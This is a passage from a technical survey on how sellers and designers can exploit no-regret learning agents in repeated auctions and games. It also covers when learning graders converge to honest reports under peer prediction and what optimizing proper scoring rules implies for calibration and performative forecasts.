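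In their example, the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, and no other fixed price earns more. Instead of setting a fixed price, the seller accepts only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing, while a bid of 1 wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

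- When its value is 1, the buyer never loses money by bidding 1, so it bids 1 throughout.
- When its value is 1/2, the total for bidding 1 reaches *T*/4 at half-time and then falls by 1/2 per round. It hits zero only at the end, so the buyer again bids 1 throughout.
- When its value is 1/4, the total reaches *T*/8 and then falls by 3/4 per round. It hits zero at round 2*T*/3, and the buyer stops.

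Between rounds *T*/2 and 2*T*/3 the seller therefore sells every item at a price of 1, which brings in *T*/6. In the last third of the game it sells half the items at that price, for another *T*/6. The total is *T*/3, compared with *T*/4 from the best fixed price.

With value 1/2, the buyer would also have done better to stop at round 2*T*/3, when its total was still *T*/6. Regret doesn't measure this, because it compares the buyer only with bids held fixed for the whole game, and neither fixed bid earns more than zero.

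The example also depends on the seller refusing bids between 0 and 1. If the seller accepted a bid of 1/2 and sold the item whenever the bid covered the price, the buyer could bid its true value of 1/2, win for free in the first half and lose in the second. The total for bidding 1/2 would stay at *T*/4 while the total for bidding 1 fell, so a mean-based learner would soon switch to bidding 1/2. The seller would then earn money only when the value is 1, for at most *T*/8 overall. So an auction that is truthful in every round would have protected this buyer.

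### Taking almost the full value

In the same example, the items are worth *T*/2 to the buyer on average. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can collect all but an arbitrarily small share of this by offering more options, and that the same auction works for any distribution of values.

Every option in their auction requires a bid of 1 and goes through three stages. At first it gives the buyer nothing and costs nothing, then it gives the item away, and then it charges 1 for the item until the end of the game. A version that guarantees the seller at least 90% of the value has about 58 options. Option 1 gives the item away for the first 5% of the game. When it starts to charge, option 2 gives the item away for the next 4.75% of the game. Each later option starts giving the item away when the one before it starts to charge, and each free period is 5% shorter than the last.

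A buyer with value 0.5 takes option 1 while it is free and builds up a total of 0.025*T*. Once option 1 costs 1, its total falls by 0.5 per round, while the total for option 2 rises from zero by 0.5 per round. The two totals meet after 0.025*T* rounds, and until then the buyer pays 1 per round for an item worth 0.5. It then switches to option 2, which stays free for another 0.0225*T* rounds, and the same thing happens once option 2 is no longer free. The buyer gets the item in almost every round and pays 1 in about half of them, so its payments equal about 95% of the items' value.

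With value 0.2, the totals meet sooner, and the buyer pays 1 in only about a fifth of the rounds. The seller therefore collects roughly the buyer's full value, whatever it is, without knowing that value or the exact learning algorithm, as long as the algorithm is mean-based. No seller can take more than the full value from a no-regret buyer in the long run, because the buyer would then regret not staying out.

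This works only if the buyer is willing to overbid. It pays 1 for an item worth 0.5 only because it has bid 1, which it does because the auction gives free items only to bids of 1. In a first-price or second-price auction, overbidding is never better than bidding one's value, so a buyer can rule it out. Braverman and colleagues concede that their auction is unnatural and very unlikely to arise in practice. The theorem also covers only mean-based learners, and many algorithms designed for changing environments aren't mean-based.

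### Buyers that never overbid

If the buyer refuses to bid above its value, the seller can still earn more than it would from the best fixed price, but the gain is smaller. In the example with values 1/4, 1/2 and 1, a bid of 1/2 now wins the item at a price of 1/2. A bid of 1/4 wins nothing in the first third of the game and wins the item at a price of 1/4 after that.

When its value is 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 throughout and pays *T*/12 in all. When its value is 1/2, it bids 1/2 for the first third, then switches to 1/4, and again pays *T*/12. When its value is 1, it bids 1/2 from the start and earns 1/2 per round. A bid of 1/4 would earn 3/4 per round after the first third, but its cumulative earnings would catch up only at the very end, so the buyer never switches and pays *T*/8. The seller's revenue is 7*T*/24, or about 0.29*T*, between the 0.25*T* from a fixed price and the 0.33*T* from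 the scheme that relies on overbidding.

In this auction the buyer gets the item in every round both when its value is 1/2 and when its value is 1, but it pays 1/3 on average in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A truthful auction can't do this, because a buyer with value 1 would simply report 1/2. To work out how far the seller can push this, let *q_i* be the probability of value *v_i*, *x_i* the buyer's average chance of getting the item at that value, and *u_i* its average profit. The seller's revenue per round is

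*Σ q_i (v_i x_i − u_i)*,

and having no regret guarantees the buyer only that

*u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) · x_j* for every lower value *v_j*.

A truthful auction must satisfy the stronger condition *u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) · x_j + u_j*, because a buyer that reports *v_j* also gets the profit that a buyer with that value would make. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller facing a no-regret buyer that never overbids can get at most the highest revenue the weaker condition allows. They also prove that a seller can come arbitrarily close to this maximum if the buyer is mean-based. In the example, the maximum is exactly 7/24 per round.

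In the auction that achieves this, the seller sets a reserve price that declines over time, and the buyer wins with any bid at or above the reserve and pays that bid. The revenue depends on the spread of the buyer's values. Suppose the chance that the value is at least *p* is 1/*p* for every *p* from 1 to *H*. Any fixed price in this range then earns 1 per round, while the average value grows like ln *H* and the revenue from the declining reserve grows like ln(ln *H*). When *H* goes from 100 to 10,000, ln *H* rises from 4.6 to 9.2, but ln(ln *H*) rises from 1.5 to 2.2. With a wide enough spread, the seller can therefore earn many times the fixed-price revenue and still leave the buyer with most of the value.

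### A learning algorithm that protects the buyer

The buyer with value 1/2 lost out in the first example because it didn't do what it would have done with value 1/4. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that compares the buyer's choices with what it would do at lower values. It runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret learner for each possible value. Each copy can either choose a bid or do whatever the copy for some lower value would do. Since each copy has no regret relative to any of these options, the buyer has no regret relative to imitating a lower value.

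Suppose the learning algorithm ensures that a buyer can't gain by behaving like a buyer with a different value, for example that a buyer with value 1/2 can't gain by behaving like one with value 1/4. Then the buyer's average purchases and payments satisfy the same conditions as those of a buyer who reports honestly in a truthful auction, even if the seller's actual rules are nothing like a truthful auction. Myerson's theorem on optimal auctions therefore applies, and the seller can't earn more than the best fixed price would, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

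The protection extends to several bidders if they all use a version of the algorithm that can also imitate higher values. The seller then can't do better than by running Myerson's optimal auction in every round.

### Several buyers, and values without a pattern

The auction that takes almost the full value from one buyer gives that buyer the item in nearly every round. To do the same with several buyers, the seller also has to find out which one values the item most and give it to that buyer. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues design an auction that does this when all the buyers are mean-based and draw their values from the same distribution.

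Their auction runs in phases. Each phase has one option for each possible value, and choosing an option enters that value as a bid in a second-price auction. In the first half of the phase, the winner pays the second-highest bid as usual. In the second half, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the gap between the two highest bids. For example, a winner that bids its value of 0.8 against a second-highest bid of 0.5 pays 0.5 in the first half and 1.1 in the second, so its average price is 0.8, equal to its value.

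Buyers bid honestly in the first half of each phase because a second-price auction rewards it, and in the second half they stick with the option that has served them best so far. By the end of the phase, another option has caught up with it. The next phase reassigns the options so that this second one stands for the buyer's true value. Cai and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue comes arbitrarily close to the average of the highest value among the buyers. The seller exploits the buyers' honest bidding, since it needs their bids to determine who should win and how much to overcharge.

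Cai and colleagues describe this auction as fairly impractical, and it again requires buyers to consider overbidding. For several buyers that never overbid, they show that two natural extensions of the single-buyer conditions allow outcomes that no auction can produce. In one of their examples, another auction earns more than the best pay-your-bid auction with a declining reserve. They don't find the optimal auction for this case.

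Another weakness of the single-buyer auction is that it relies on values coming from a fixed distribution. A buyer with value 0.5 pays 1 in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. If the value is 0.5 only in the rounds when the buyer gets the item free, and 0 in all others, the seller earns almost nothing. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers*, therefore look for an auction that works even when an adversary picks the values.

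The construction starts with a buyer whose value is always either 1 or 2. The seller offers one permanent option priced slightly below 2, which gives the buyer a small profit in every round when its value is 2. The seller also offers a series of short-lived options. Each is free briefly, then costs 1 for most of its life, and finally costs 2 briefly before it expires. When its value is 1, the buyer uses whichever short-lived option is active, because the early free rounds give that option a positive total profit. When its value is 2, the buyer prefers the permanent option, because no short-lived option lasts long enough to build up a larger total. The buyer therefore pays close to its current value in most rounds, even if an adversary chooses when each value occurs.

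Deng and colleagues generalize this to any values between 0 and 1. To limit the seller's loss to a fraction ε of the maximum possible value, their auction needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε³ options. They prove that any auction whose terms are fixed in advance needs at least on the order of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is about 2,300 options against a minimum of 10. A buyer with thousands of options may take a long time to learn anything about them.

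### Swap regret and the value of commitment

The same kind of exploitation is possible outside auctions. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study repeated games between a learner and an "optimizer", a player who knows how the learner behaves. Their benchmark is the optimizer's Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by publicly committing to a possibly random strategy and letting the other player respond optimally. A designer who announces a mechanism and keeps to it gets this value when participants respond rationally. Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get nearly this much or more if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

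The optimizer can't get more if the learner has only two actions, which is why the seller's trick gained nothing in the simplified example at the start of this section. If the learner has three actions, the optimizer sometimes can get more. In the following game, adapted slightly from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

| Optimizer plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
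|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half of the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half of the time or less, it can't earn more than zero on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

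Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, Left has the highest total payoff, Right stays at zero and Middle falls to −*T*/2. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total soon drops below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best action, but its total takes the rest of the game to return to zero. The optimizer earns 2 per round for nearly half the game, or almost *T* in total. It only needs to know that the learner is mean-based to do this.

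The learner has almost no regret, because none of its three actions would have earned more than zero over the whole game. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned about *T*/2 more. Swap regret, which came up earlier with first-price auctions, is the most that a learner could have gained from replacements like this one:

*Swap regret(T) = max over π of Σ [u(π(a(t)), t) − u(a(t), t)]*,

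where *π* assigns a replacement to each action. A learner has no swap regret if this amount, averaged over rounds, goes to zero.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Because the learner has no swap regret, each action it plays often must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The optimizer could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by committing to that average play from the start. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes that, in the long run, an optimizer facing this kind of learner does best to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round.

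No weaker condition gives the same protection in all games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner that can have high swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer earns more than its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to *T*. Having no swap regret is also Pareto-optimal, according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well against every optimizer and better against some. But some algorithms that have swap regret are Pareto-optimal too, so a learner that expects particular opponents might reasonably choose one of those.

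Finding the best way to exploit a mean-based learner can be difficult. Deng and colleagues showed that the optimizer only has to track the running totals of the learner's actions and steer them along the most profitable path. They left open whether and how that path can be computed.

### Limits of the protection

These results assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. In the auction with values 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the seller earned *T*/3 instead of *T*/4 even though the buyer had no swap regret. The buyer had only two bids available at each value, and no rule for replacing one with the other would have improved its result. It would have gained only by bidding at one value as it did at another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that games with private information require stronger conditions than no swap regret, and that even when the payoffs are known,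 the optimizer's advantage can take a very long time to disappear.

A player can still get its Stackelberg value against an opponent that has no swap regret, and that value can be well above what the player would earn as an ordinary learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms. One of them can gain by committing to a strategy instead of learning, unless both already earn close to their Stackelberg values.

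The theory becomes harder when one designer faces several learners, as in most real markets. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the designer earns less than its Stackelberg value, so that value is no longer guaranteed. The learners can also lose their guarantee against manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose algorithms set prices on a marketplace, where the owner can adjust its behaviour to exploit them. It calls a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if the owner can do no better by changing its behaviour over time than by sticking to one fixed strategy. A group can be manipulable even if each learner has no swap regret, because the learners choose their actions independently.

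Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that pass the test in any game, as long as all the learners use them. The sellers don't need to know what the marketplace owner wants. But the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. If fast no-regret algorithms could protect a group of learners in every game, they would also provide a fast way to find Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

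## Theorems on peer prediction: when learners settle on honest reports

In peer prediction, paying graders simply for agreeing makes uninformative reports earn more than honest ones. Under a better mechanism, two learning graders provably come to base their reports on what they see. This holds even for multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm that can leave the losing bidder in a second-price auction underbidding forever. The result is surprising because honesty is a dominant strategy in that auction but only an equilibrium in peer prediction.

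### Paying for agreement beyond chance

The better mechanism is correlated agreement. It pays a grader for agreeing with its peer on the same essay and subtracts a penalty for agreeing across different essays. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study a version in which two graders see one new essay per round. Each gets a private signal of 0 (bad) or 1 (good) and reports 0 or 1. If *x(t)* is a grader's report in round *t* and *y(t)* is its peer's, the grader receives

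*agree(x(t), y(t)) − agree(x(t), y(t−1))*,

where *agree* is 1 if the two reports are the same and 0 otherwise. The peer's payment has the same form.

Suppose both graders see 0 with probability 0.4, both see 1 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. A grader who "flips" always reports the opposite of their signal.

| Strategies | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across essays | Average payment |
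|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both flip | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both always report 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One honest, one always reports 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One honest, one flips | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Graders who agree without reading now earn nothing, because they agree just as often across essays as on the same one.

More generally, suppose a grader reports truthfully with probability *p₀* when it sees 0 and *p₁* when it sees 1, and write *q₀* and *q₁* for its peer. Its average payment is

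*2 · (P(00)P(11) − P(01)P(10)) · (p₀ + p₁ − 1) · (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*.

The term *p₀ + p₁ − 1* is 1 for an honest grader, 0 for one that ignores its signal and −1 for one that flips its signal. If the signals are positively correlated, a grader's best response is therefore to be honest when its peer's term is positive and to flip when it is negative. Joint honesty and joint flipping are both strict equilibria. Uninformative reporting is also an equilibrium, but if one grader's term moves even slightly away from 0, the other does better by switching to honesty or flipping.

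The subtraction also makes honesty an equilibrium again when most essays are good. In the earlier example with 95% good essays, a grader with a bad impression expects its peer to share that impression with probability 0.36, while an honest peer reports "bad" 14% of the time overall. Under correlated agreement, reporting "bad" therefore earns 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22 on average, and reporting "good" earns 0.64 − 0.86 = −0.22.

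### Why low regret isn't enough

Low regret alone still doesn't make graders honest. If both always report 1, each earns zero in every round. Neither has any regret, because an honest report would also have earned zero. The peer's current and previous reports are the same, so any report matches both or neither.

Feng, Yu and Chen prove that changing the payment rule to punish constant reports can't work in general. For any mechanism whose payments depend only on a bounded number of recent rounds, some pair of no-regret learners never becomes honest.

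The proof constructs such a pair. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on rounds. At the start of each block, each grader draws a list of fake signals at random, with the same frequencies as its real ones. It then chooses whether to report the fake signals as they are, flip them, or report all 1s or all 0s. It chooses with a form of multiplicative weights, based on how each option would have done in earlier blocks, so it has little regret about how it used the fake signals.

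The peer's reports don't depend on the essays, so a grader's real impressions predict those reports no better than made-up ones. Both graders therefore have low regret compared with honest reporting, although their reports contain no information about the essays. Payments near the start of a block also depend on reports from the previous block, so the blocks get longer to make these rounds a negligible share of the total.

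The graders can also fix one such sequence of reports when they learn the rules, then follow it. The theorem requires only that they have low regret against each other. A fallback like the one in Kolumbus and Nisan's contrived auction learners should extend the guarantee to other opponents.

The converse does hold for correlated agreement. If both graders settle on honest reporting, neither has regret in the long run, because no other option does better on average against an honest peer.

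### Learners that follow their totals

To get a positive result, Feng, Yu and Chen restrict the learning rule. Each grader chooses among four options: honesty, flipping, always 1 and always 0. It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned against its peer's actual reports, and a fixed function turns the four totals into probabilities. This function has to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the totals, so relabelling the options makes no difference.
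- An option with a higher total never gets a lower probability.
- As one option's lead over all the others grows without limit, its probability approaches 1.

These learners resemble mean-based learners, except that the function stays the same in every round. Examples include multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, "follow the perturbed leader" with a fixed noise distribution, and an agent that plays the option with the highest total.

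The theorem states that both graders eventually settle on the same option, either honesty or flipping. It requires that the two graders' signals be positively correlated and that each round's pair of signals be drawn independently from the same distribution. A later revision added one further condition.

Two features of the payments simplify the proof. First, the total for always reporting 1 stays between −1 and 1, because each round's penalty cancels the previous round's reward. The total for always reporting 0 stays in the same range. Second, honesty and flipping earn opposite amounts in every round. If *R* is a grader's total for honesty, its total for flipping is −*R*, so *R* almost completely describes what the grader has learned. Let *S* be the peer's total for honesty.

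In the example with the payment table, *R* changes on average by 0.3 times the difference between the peer's chance of being honest and its chance of flipping. For multiplicative weights with learning rate *η*, the average change in *R* per round is about

*0.3 · tanh(ηS/2)*.

Near zero, tanh is roughly equal to its argument, and it levels off at 1 or −1. With *η* = 0.1, a peer total of 10 raises *R* by about 0.14 per round, and a peer total of 50 raises it by nearly 0.30. When one grader is honest, honesty therefore becomes more profitable for the other, and the other's total rises too. If both totals are negative, each lowers the other further and both graders move towards flipping. If the signs differ, each total moves the other towards zero.

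### The proof in four steps

The proof first shows that the grader can't settle on constant reports. Whichever of honesty and flipping has a non-negative total always has the highest total or ties for it, so the grader chooses it with probability at least 1/4. The only possible exception would be a total of 0 for honesty and 1 for a constant report, and a divisibility argument shows that the payments never produce this case.

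The next step rules out a permanent mismatch. Suppose one grader has a large total for honesty while its peer has a large total for flipping. Each grader then loses an average of nearly 0.3 per round from its favoured option. Feng, Yu and Chen compare this to a gambler playing at unfavourable odds, whose money eventually runs low. At some point, at least one grader no longer has a large lead for its option.

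From there, a lucky run can give both graders a large total for the same option. For example, suppose both report honestly while their signals alternate together between 0 and 1. Each report then matches the peer's current report and differs from the peer's previous one, so each grader earns 1 per round. The probability of a long enough run is above some fixed positive number whatever happened before, so with repeated chances such a run eventually occurs.

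Finally, once both totals are large and have the same sign, they tend to keep growing. The chance that they ever fall back shrinks exponentially with their size. If they do fall back, the earlier steps apply again and the graders get another attempt. With probability 1, one of these attempts succeeds permanently, and from then on the lead of the shared option grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

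Here, each step one grader takes towards honesty gives the other more evidence in favour of honesty. The second-price auction with fixed values lacked this feedback because one bidder's learning stopped the other from getting more evidence.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. In the example, the proof's lower bound on the probability of the lucky run is less than 10^(−40,000). The actual time is likely far shorter, because the graders don't need one perfect run. With *η* = 0.1, the feedback formula implies that small totals with the same sign double on average in fewer than 50 rounds.

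### The correction

The 2022 version of the theorem required only the three conditions on the learning rule. In the revised text, Feng, Yu and Chen thank Sergey Alexeev for finding a problem with the convergence claim. As the shared option's lead grows, the chance of choosing anything else goes to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that a grader ever stops choosing other options. For example, if it deviates with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, it deviates infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

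The revision therefore adds a summability condition. When an option leads by *x*, the chance of choosing any other option must be at most *q(x)*, where *q* never increases and

*∫ q(x) dx*, taken from 1 to infinity, is finite.

Since the lead grows at least in proportion to time, the chances of deviating then have a finite sum, so each grader deviates only finitely many times. Without the condition, the proof still shows that both graders' probabilities of choosing the same option, honesty or flipping, approach 1, but not that the graders ever stop deviating.

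Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets the condition. If one option leads by *x*, each of the other three is at most exp(−*ηx*) times as likely, so *q(x)* = 3 · exp(−*ηx*) works. Its integral is 3 · exp(−*η*)/*η*, or about 27 for *η* = 0.1. In the example, once both totals for honesty have reached 50 and are growing by 0.3 per round, the expected number of times a grader chooses another option in the rest of the game is about 0.5.

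An agent that always plays the leading option meets the condition trivially. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm meets it if the noise has a finite average size, as any bounded noise does. So the correction excludes some unusual learning rules, but the main result still holds for the standard ones.

### What the simulations show

Feng, Yu and Chen also simulated seven learning algorithms, running each for 400 repetitions of 800 rounds. They measured how early the graders settled on their final option, counting only repetitions in which both ended with the same option. Graders using follow the perturbed leader settled earlier when the noise ranged up to 4 than when it ranged up to 8. Removing the noise did not make them settle any earlier than they did with noise of up to 2.

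According to the revised text, these simulations don't test the theorem. The option the learners ended up sharing could be a constant report, so their agreement doesn't establish honesty. The signal probabilities were also wrong. The stated values for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The code drew 11 with probability 0.2, and the resulting distribution violates the theorem's assumption about signals. The revision keeps the original figures as illustrations of behaviour over a limited number of rounds.

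With the signals the code drew, when a grader sees 1, its peer is equally likely to have seen 0 or 1. Honest reporting is still a strict equilibrium under the payment formula, but it earns only 0.08 per round. The learners may therefore have behaved much as the theorem would predict, but the simulations can't confirm this.

### Honest or flipped?

In the example with the payment table, learners are as likely to end up flipping as honest if all their totals start at zero. Replacing every signal with its opposite and swapping honesty and flipping throughout turns any history that ends in joint honesty into one that ends in joint flipping. Every report and payment stays the same, and the two histories are equally likely.

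In this case, no payment rule or statistical test that uses only the reports can tell the two outcomes apart. The designer needs outside information, such as a few essays whose quality it already knows. Knowing what share of the essays are good can also be enough. If 95% are good and each grader's impression is right 90% of the time, honest graders will call 86% of the essays good and flipping graders 14%. Once the designer knows that the graders are flipping, it can recover their impressions by reversing the labels.

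Another approach is to start learners close to honesty. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims that agents converge to truthful reports under a different peer-prediction score when each agent's policy is confined to the neighbourhood of a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. The result depends largely on this restriction, because an agent that flips all its reports gets exactly the same score as an honest one.

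### More signals than reports

The theorem applies only when there are two possible signals. Feng, Yu and Chen leave open whether any mechanism can guarantee the same kind of convergence with more than two.

Real graders form more detailed impressions than "good" or "bad", even if they can report only one of the two. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models an impression as a number and supposes the designer asks graders to report "high" if it exceeds some threshold. In the paper's main example, each impression is the sum of a shared quality and the grader's own noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution.

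Under simple agreement, a threshold of 0.1 doesn't last. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high" under that threshold, but it sees only about a 0.48 chance that its peer's impression is above 0.1, so it does better to report "low". Once graders just above the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above that do better to switch too. Eventually everyone reports "low". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift.

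Frongillo and colleagues get better results with a mechanism that, like correlated agreement, penalizes agreement across tasks. Under some conditions, its informative thresholds are stable and its uninformative equilibria are unstable. But in many cases it has only one informative threshold, which depends on the distribution of impressions, not on the designer's instructions. Learners could therefore settle on reports that are informative but use a different standard for "good" than the designer asked for.

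### Learning rates and the cost of effort

The theorem also requires the learning rule to stay fixed throughout the game, so it doesn't cover learning rates that fall over time. With the formula used earlier, multiplicative weights has a constant learning rate of about 0.012 in a game with four options and 10,000 rounds. But the theorem describes what would happen if the game went on forever, so it doesn't establish how honest the graders are by round 10,000. By the feedback formula, small totals would double about every 400 rounds, which suggests that 10,000 rounds would usually be enough.

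A more serious omission is effort. Agents in the model get their signals without any work, while a real grader has to read the essay. Suppose reading lowers a grader's payoff by 0.05 per round. Honesty and flipping both require reading, but a constant report doesn't. In the example, honesty then beats a constant report only if the peer's chance of being honest exceeds its chance of flipping by more than 1/6. Learners that start with equal probabilities don't meet this condition, so honesty and flipping both fall behind constant reports on average from the first round.

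Random early gains could still lead the graders to settle on honesty. But if both settle on constant reports instead, neither has a reason to switch, because reading the essays would cost 0.05 and earn nothing. The proof's first step also fails, because the totals for honesty and flipping don't add up to zero once both include the cost of reading. A grader that has stopped reading also has no signals to calculate what honesty would have earned.

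## Theorems on scoring rules: what optimizing a proper score leads to

A single forecaster facing a strictly proper scoring rule should be the easiest case for a truthfulness guarantee. The rule has no ties, and no other participant can change what honesty pays. Suppose an event has probability *p*, whatever the forecaster announces. Under the quadratic rule, with the loss defined as 1 minus the score, a forecast of *q* has an expected loss of

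*(q − p)² + p(1 − p)*.

The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term has its only minimum at *q* = *p*. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the forecast a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope is 2(*q* − *p*), so with a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the gap between *q* and *p*. A forecast that starts at 0.1 when the true probability is 0.7 gets within 0.01 of it after 19 steps.

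In practice the forecaster sees only whether the event happened, so each step moves the forecast towards 1 if it did and towards 0 if it didn't. If each step covers 2% of the distance, the forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.7 with a typical error of about 0.05. If the steps instead shrink so that the forecast equals the running average of past outcomes, the typical error falls to about 0.005 after 10,000 days and keeps falling.

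Other strictly proper rules lead to the same place. Let *G(q)* be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief *q*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, derive a gradient that for two outcomes amounts to

*G″(q) · (p − q)*.

If *G* curves upwards everywhere, the slope of the expected score is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. The curvature also affects the speed of learning. A neural network usually computes an unrestricted number and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. Suppose it forecasts 0.001 when the true probability is 0.7. The slope with respect to the unrestricted number is about 0.7 under the logarithmic score and 0.0014 under the quadratic score. Both rules are strictly incentive compatible, but the network starts to correct itself about 500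 times more slowly under the quadratic score.

### Models that can't express the truth

A trained model that computes its forecasts from features of each case may be unable to represent the true probabilities. Its forecasts could still be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss doesn't guarantee this, even if the minimization is perfect and the model could have produced calibrated forecasts.

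Their counterexample has a single feature *x*. In half of the cases the event doesn't happen and *x* is uniform between −3 and 1. In the other half it happens and *x* is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability is therefore 0 when *x* is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, and the curve with the lowest logarithmic loss is roughly

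*1 / (1 + exp(−1.45x))*.

At *x* = 0.9 the fitted curve gives a forecast of 0.79, but the true probability is 0.5. At *x* = 1.2 it gives 0.85, but the true probability is 1. Logistic regression can also produce a constant forecast of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated. But the constant forecast has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the miscalibrated curve over the calibrated constant forecast.

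In this example, someone could improve the fitted model without looking at *x*, just by relabelling its forecasts. Replacing every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and rounding the others to 0 or 1, would give the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such relabelling would lower its expected loss. Perfect calibration means that each forecast matches how often the event happens when the model makes that forecast. If the event happens half the time when the model forecasts 0.8, for instance, changing 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the loss. Relabelling is the same operation as the replacement rule in swap regret, a connection that Błasiok and colleagues trace to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998.

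Real models come close to this condition at best, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gradual relabellings, in which the adjustment to a forecast never changes faster than the forecast itself. The *post-processing gap* is the most that such a relabelling could cut the expected quadratic loss. The *smooth calibration error* is

*max over η of E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))]*,

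where *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), *f(x)* is the forecast and *η* is any gradual function with values between −1 and 1. The theorem says that

*(calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · (calibration error)*.

For the upper bound, adding *η* to the forecasts lowers the loss by twice the expression being maximized, minus the average of *η*², so the reduction is at most twice the calibration error. For the lower bound, if *β* is the calibration error, adding *βη* lowers the loss by 2*β*² minus a term no larger than *β*², so the reduction is at least *β*². A model that always forecasts 0.6 for an event with probability 0.5 has a calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which meets the lower bound exactly.

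This condition is local, so a model can satisfy it while its loss is far above the minimum. The condition may explain why large neural networks are often well calibrated. A network can carry out a simple relabelling with a few extra layers, whereas logistic regression can't. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimizes the quadratic loss plus *λ* times a measure of the model's complexity. If the family of models includes every gradual relabelling of its members, and a relabelling adds at most 1 to the complexity, the calibration error is at most √*λ*. They conjecture that ordinary gradient training also makes such easy improvements, but call this informal and speculative.

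The condition concerns the loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets exactly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on new data. Calibration is also weaker than honesty. A model that has enough information to predict which days will be rainy, but forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day, is perfectly calibrated. Only the pressure to lower the loss further pushes it to use that information.

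### Forecasts that change the outcome

The truthfulness guarantee for proper scores assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails when, for example, people withdraw their savings because a newspaper predicts a bank run.

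Suppose that announcing *q* makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.5*q*. The forecast *q* = 0.4 is self-confirming, because announcing it makes the probability 0.4. But training a forecaster with quadratic loss can lead it to either 0.4 or 0, depending on whether the training accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome.

If training treats the outcome as given, it compares the forecast with the current probability and moves it towards that probability. The slope of the loss is

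*2(q − (0.2 + 0.5q)) = q − 0.4*,

so the forecast settles at 0.4, where the expected loss is 0.24. Retraining from scratch after each announcement has the same result. A forecast of 0.8 makes the probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 makes it 0.5, and the gap to 0.4 halves each time.

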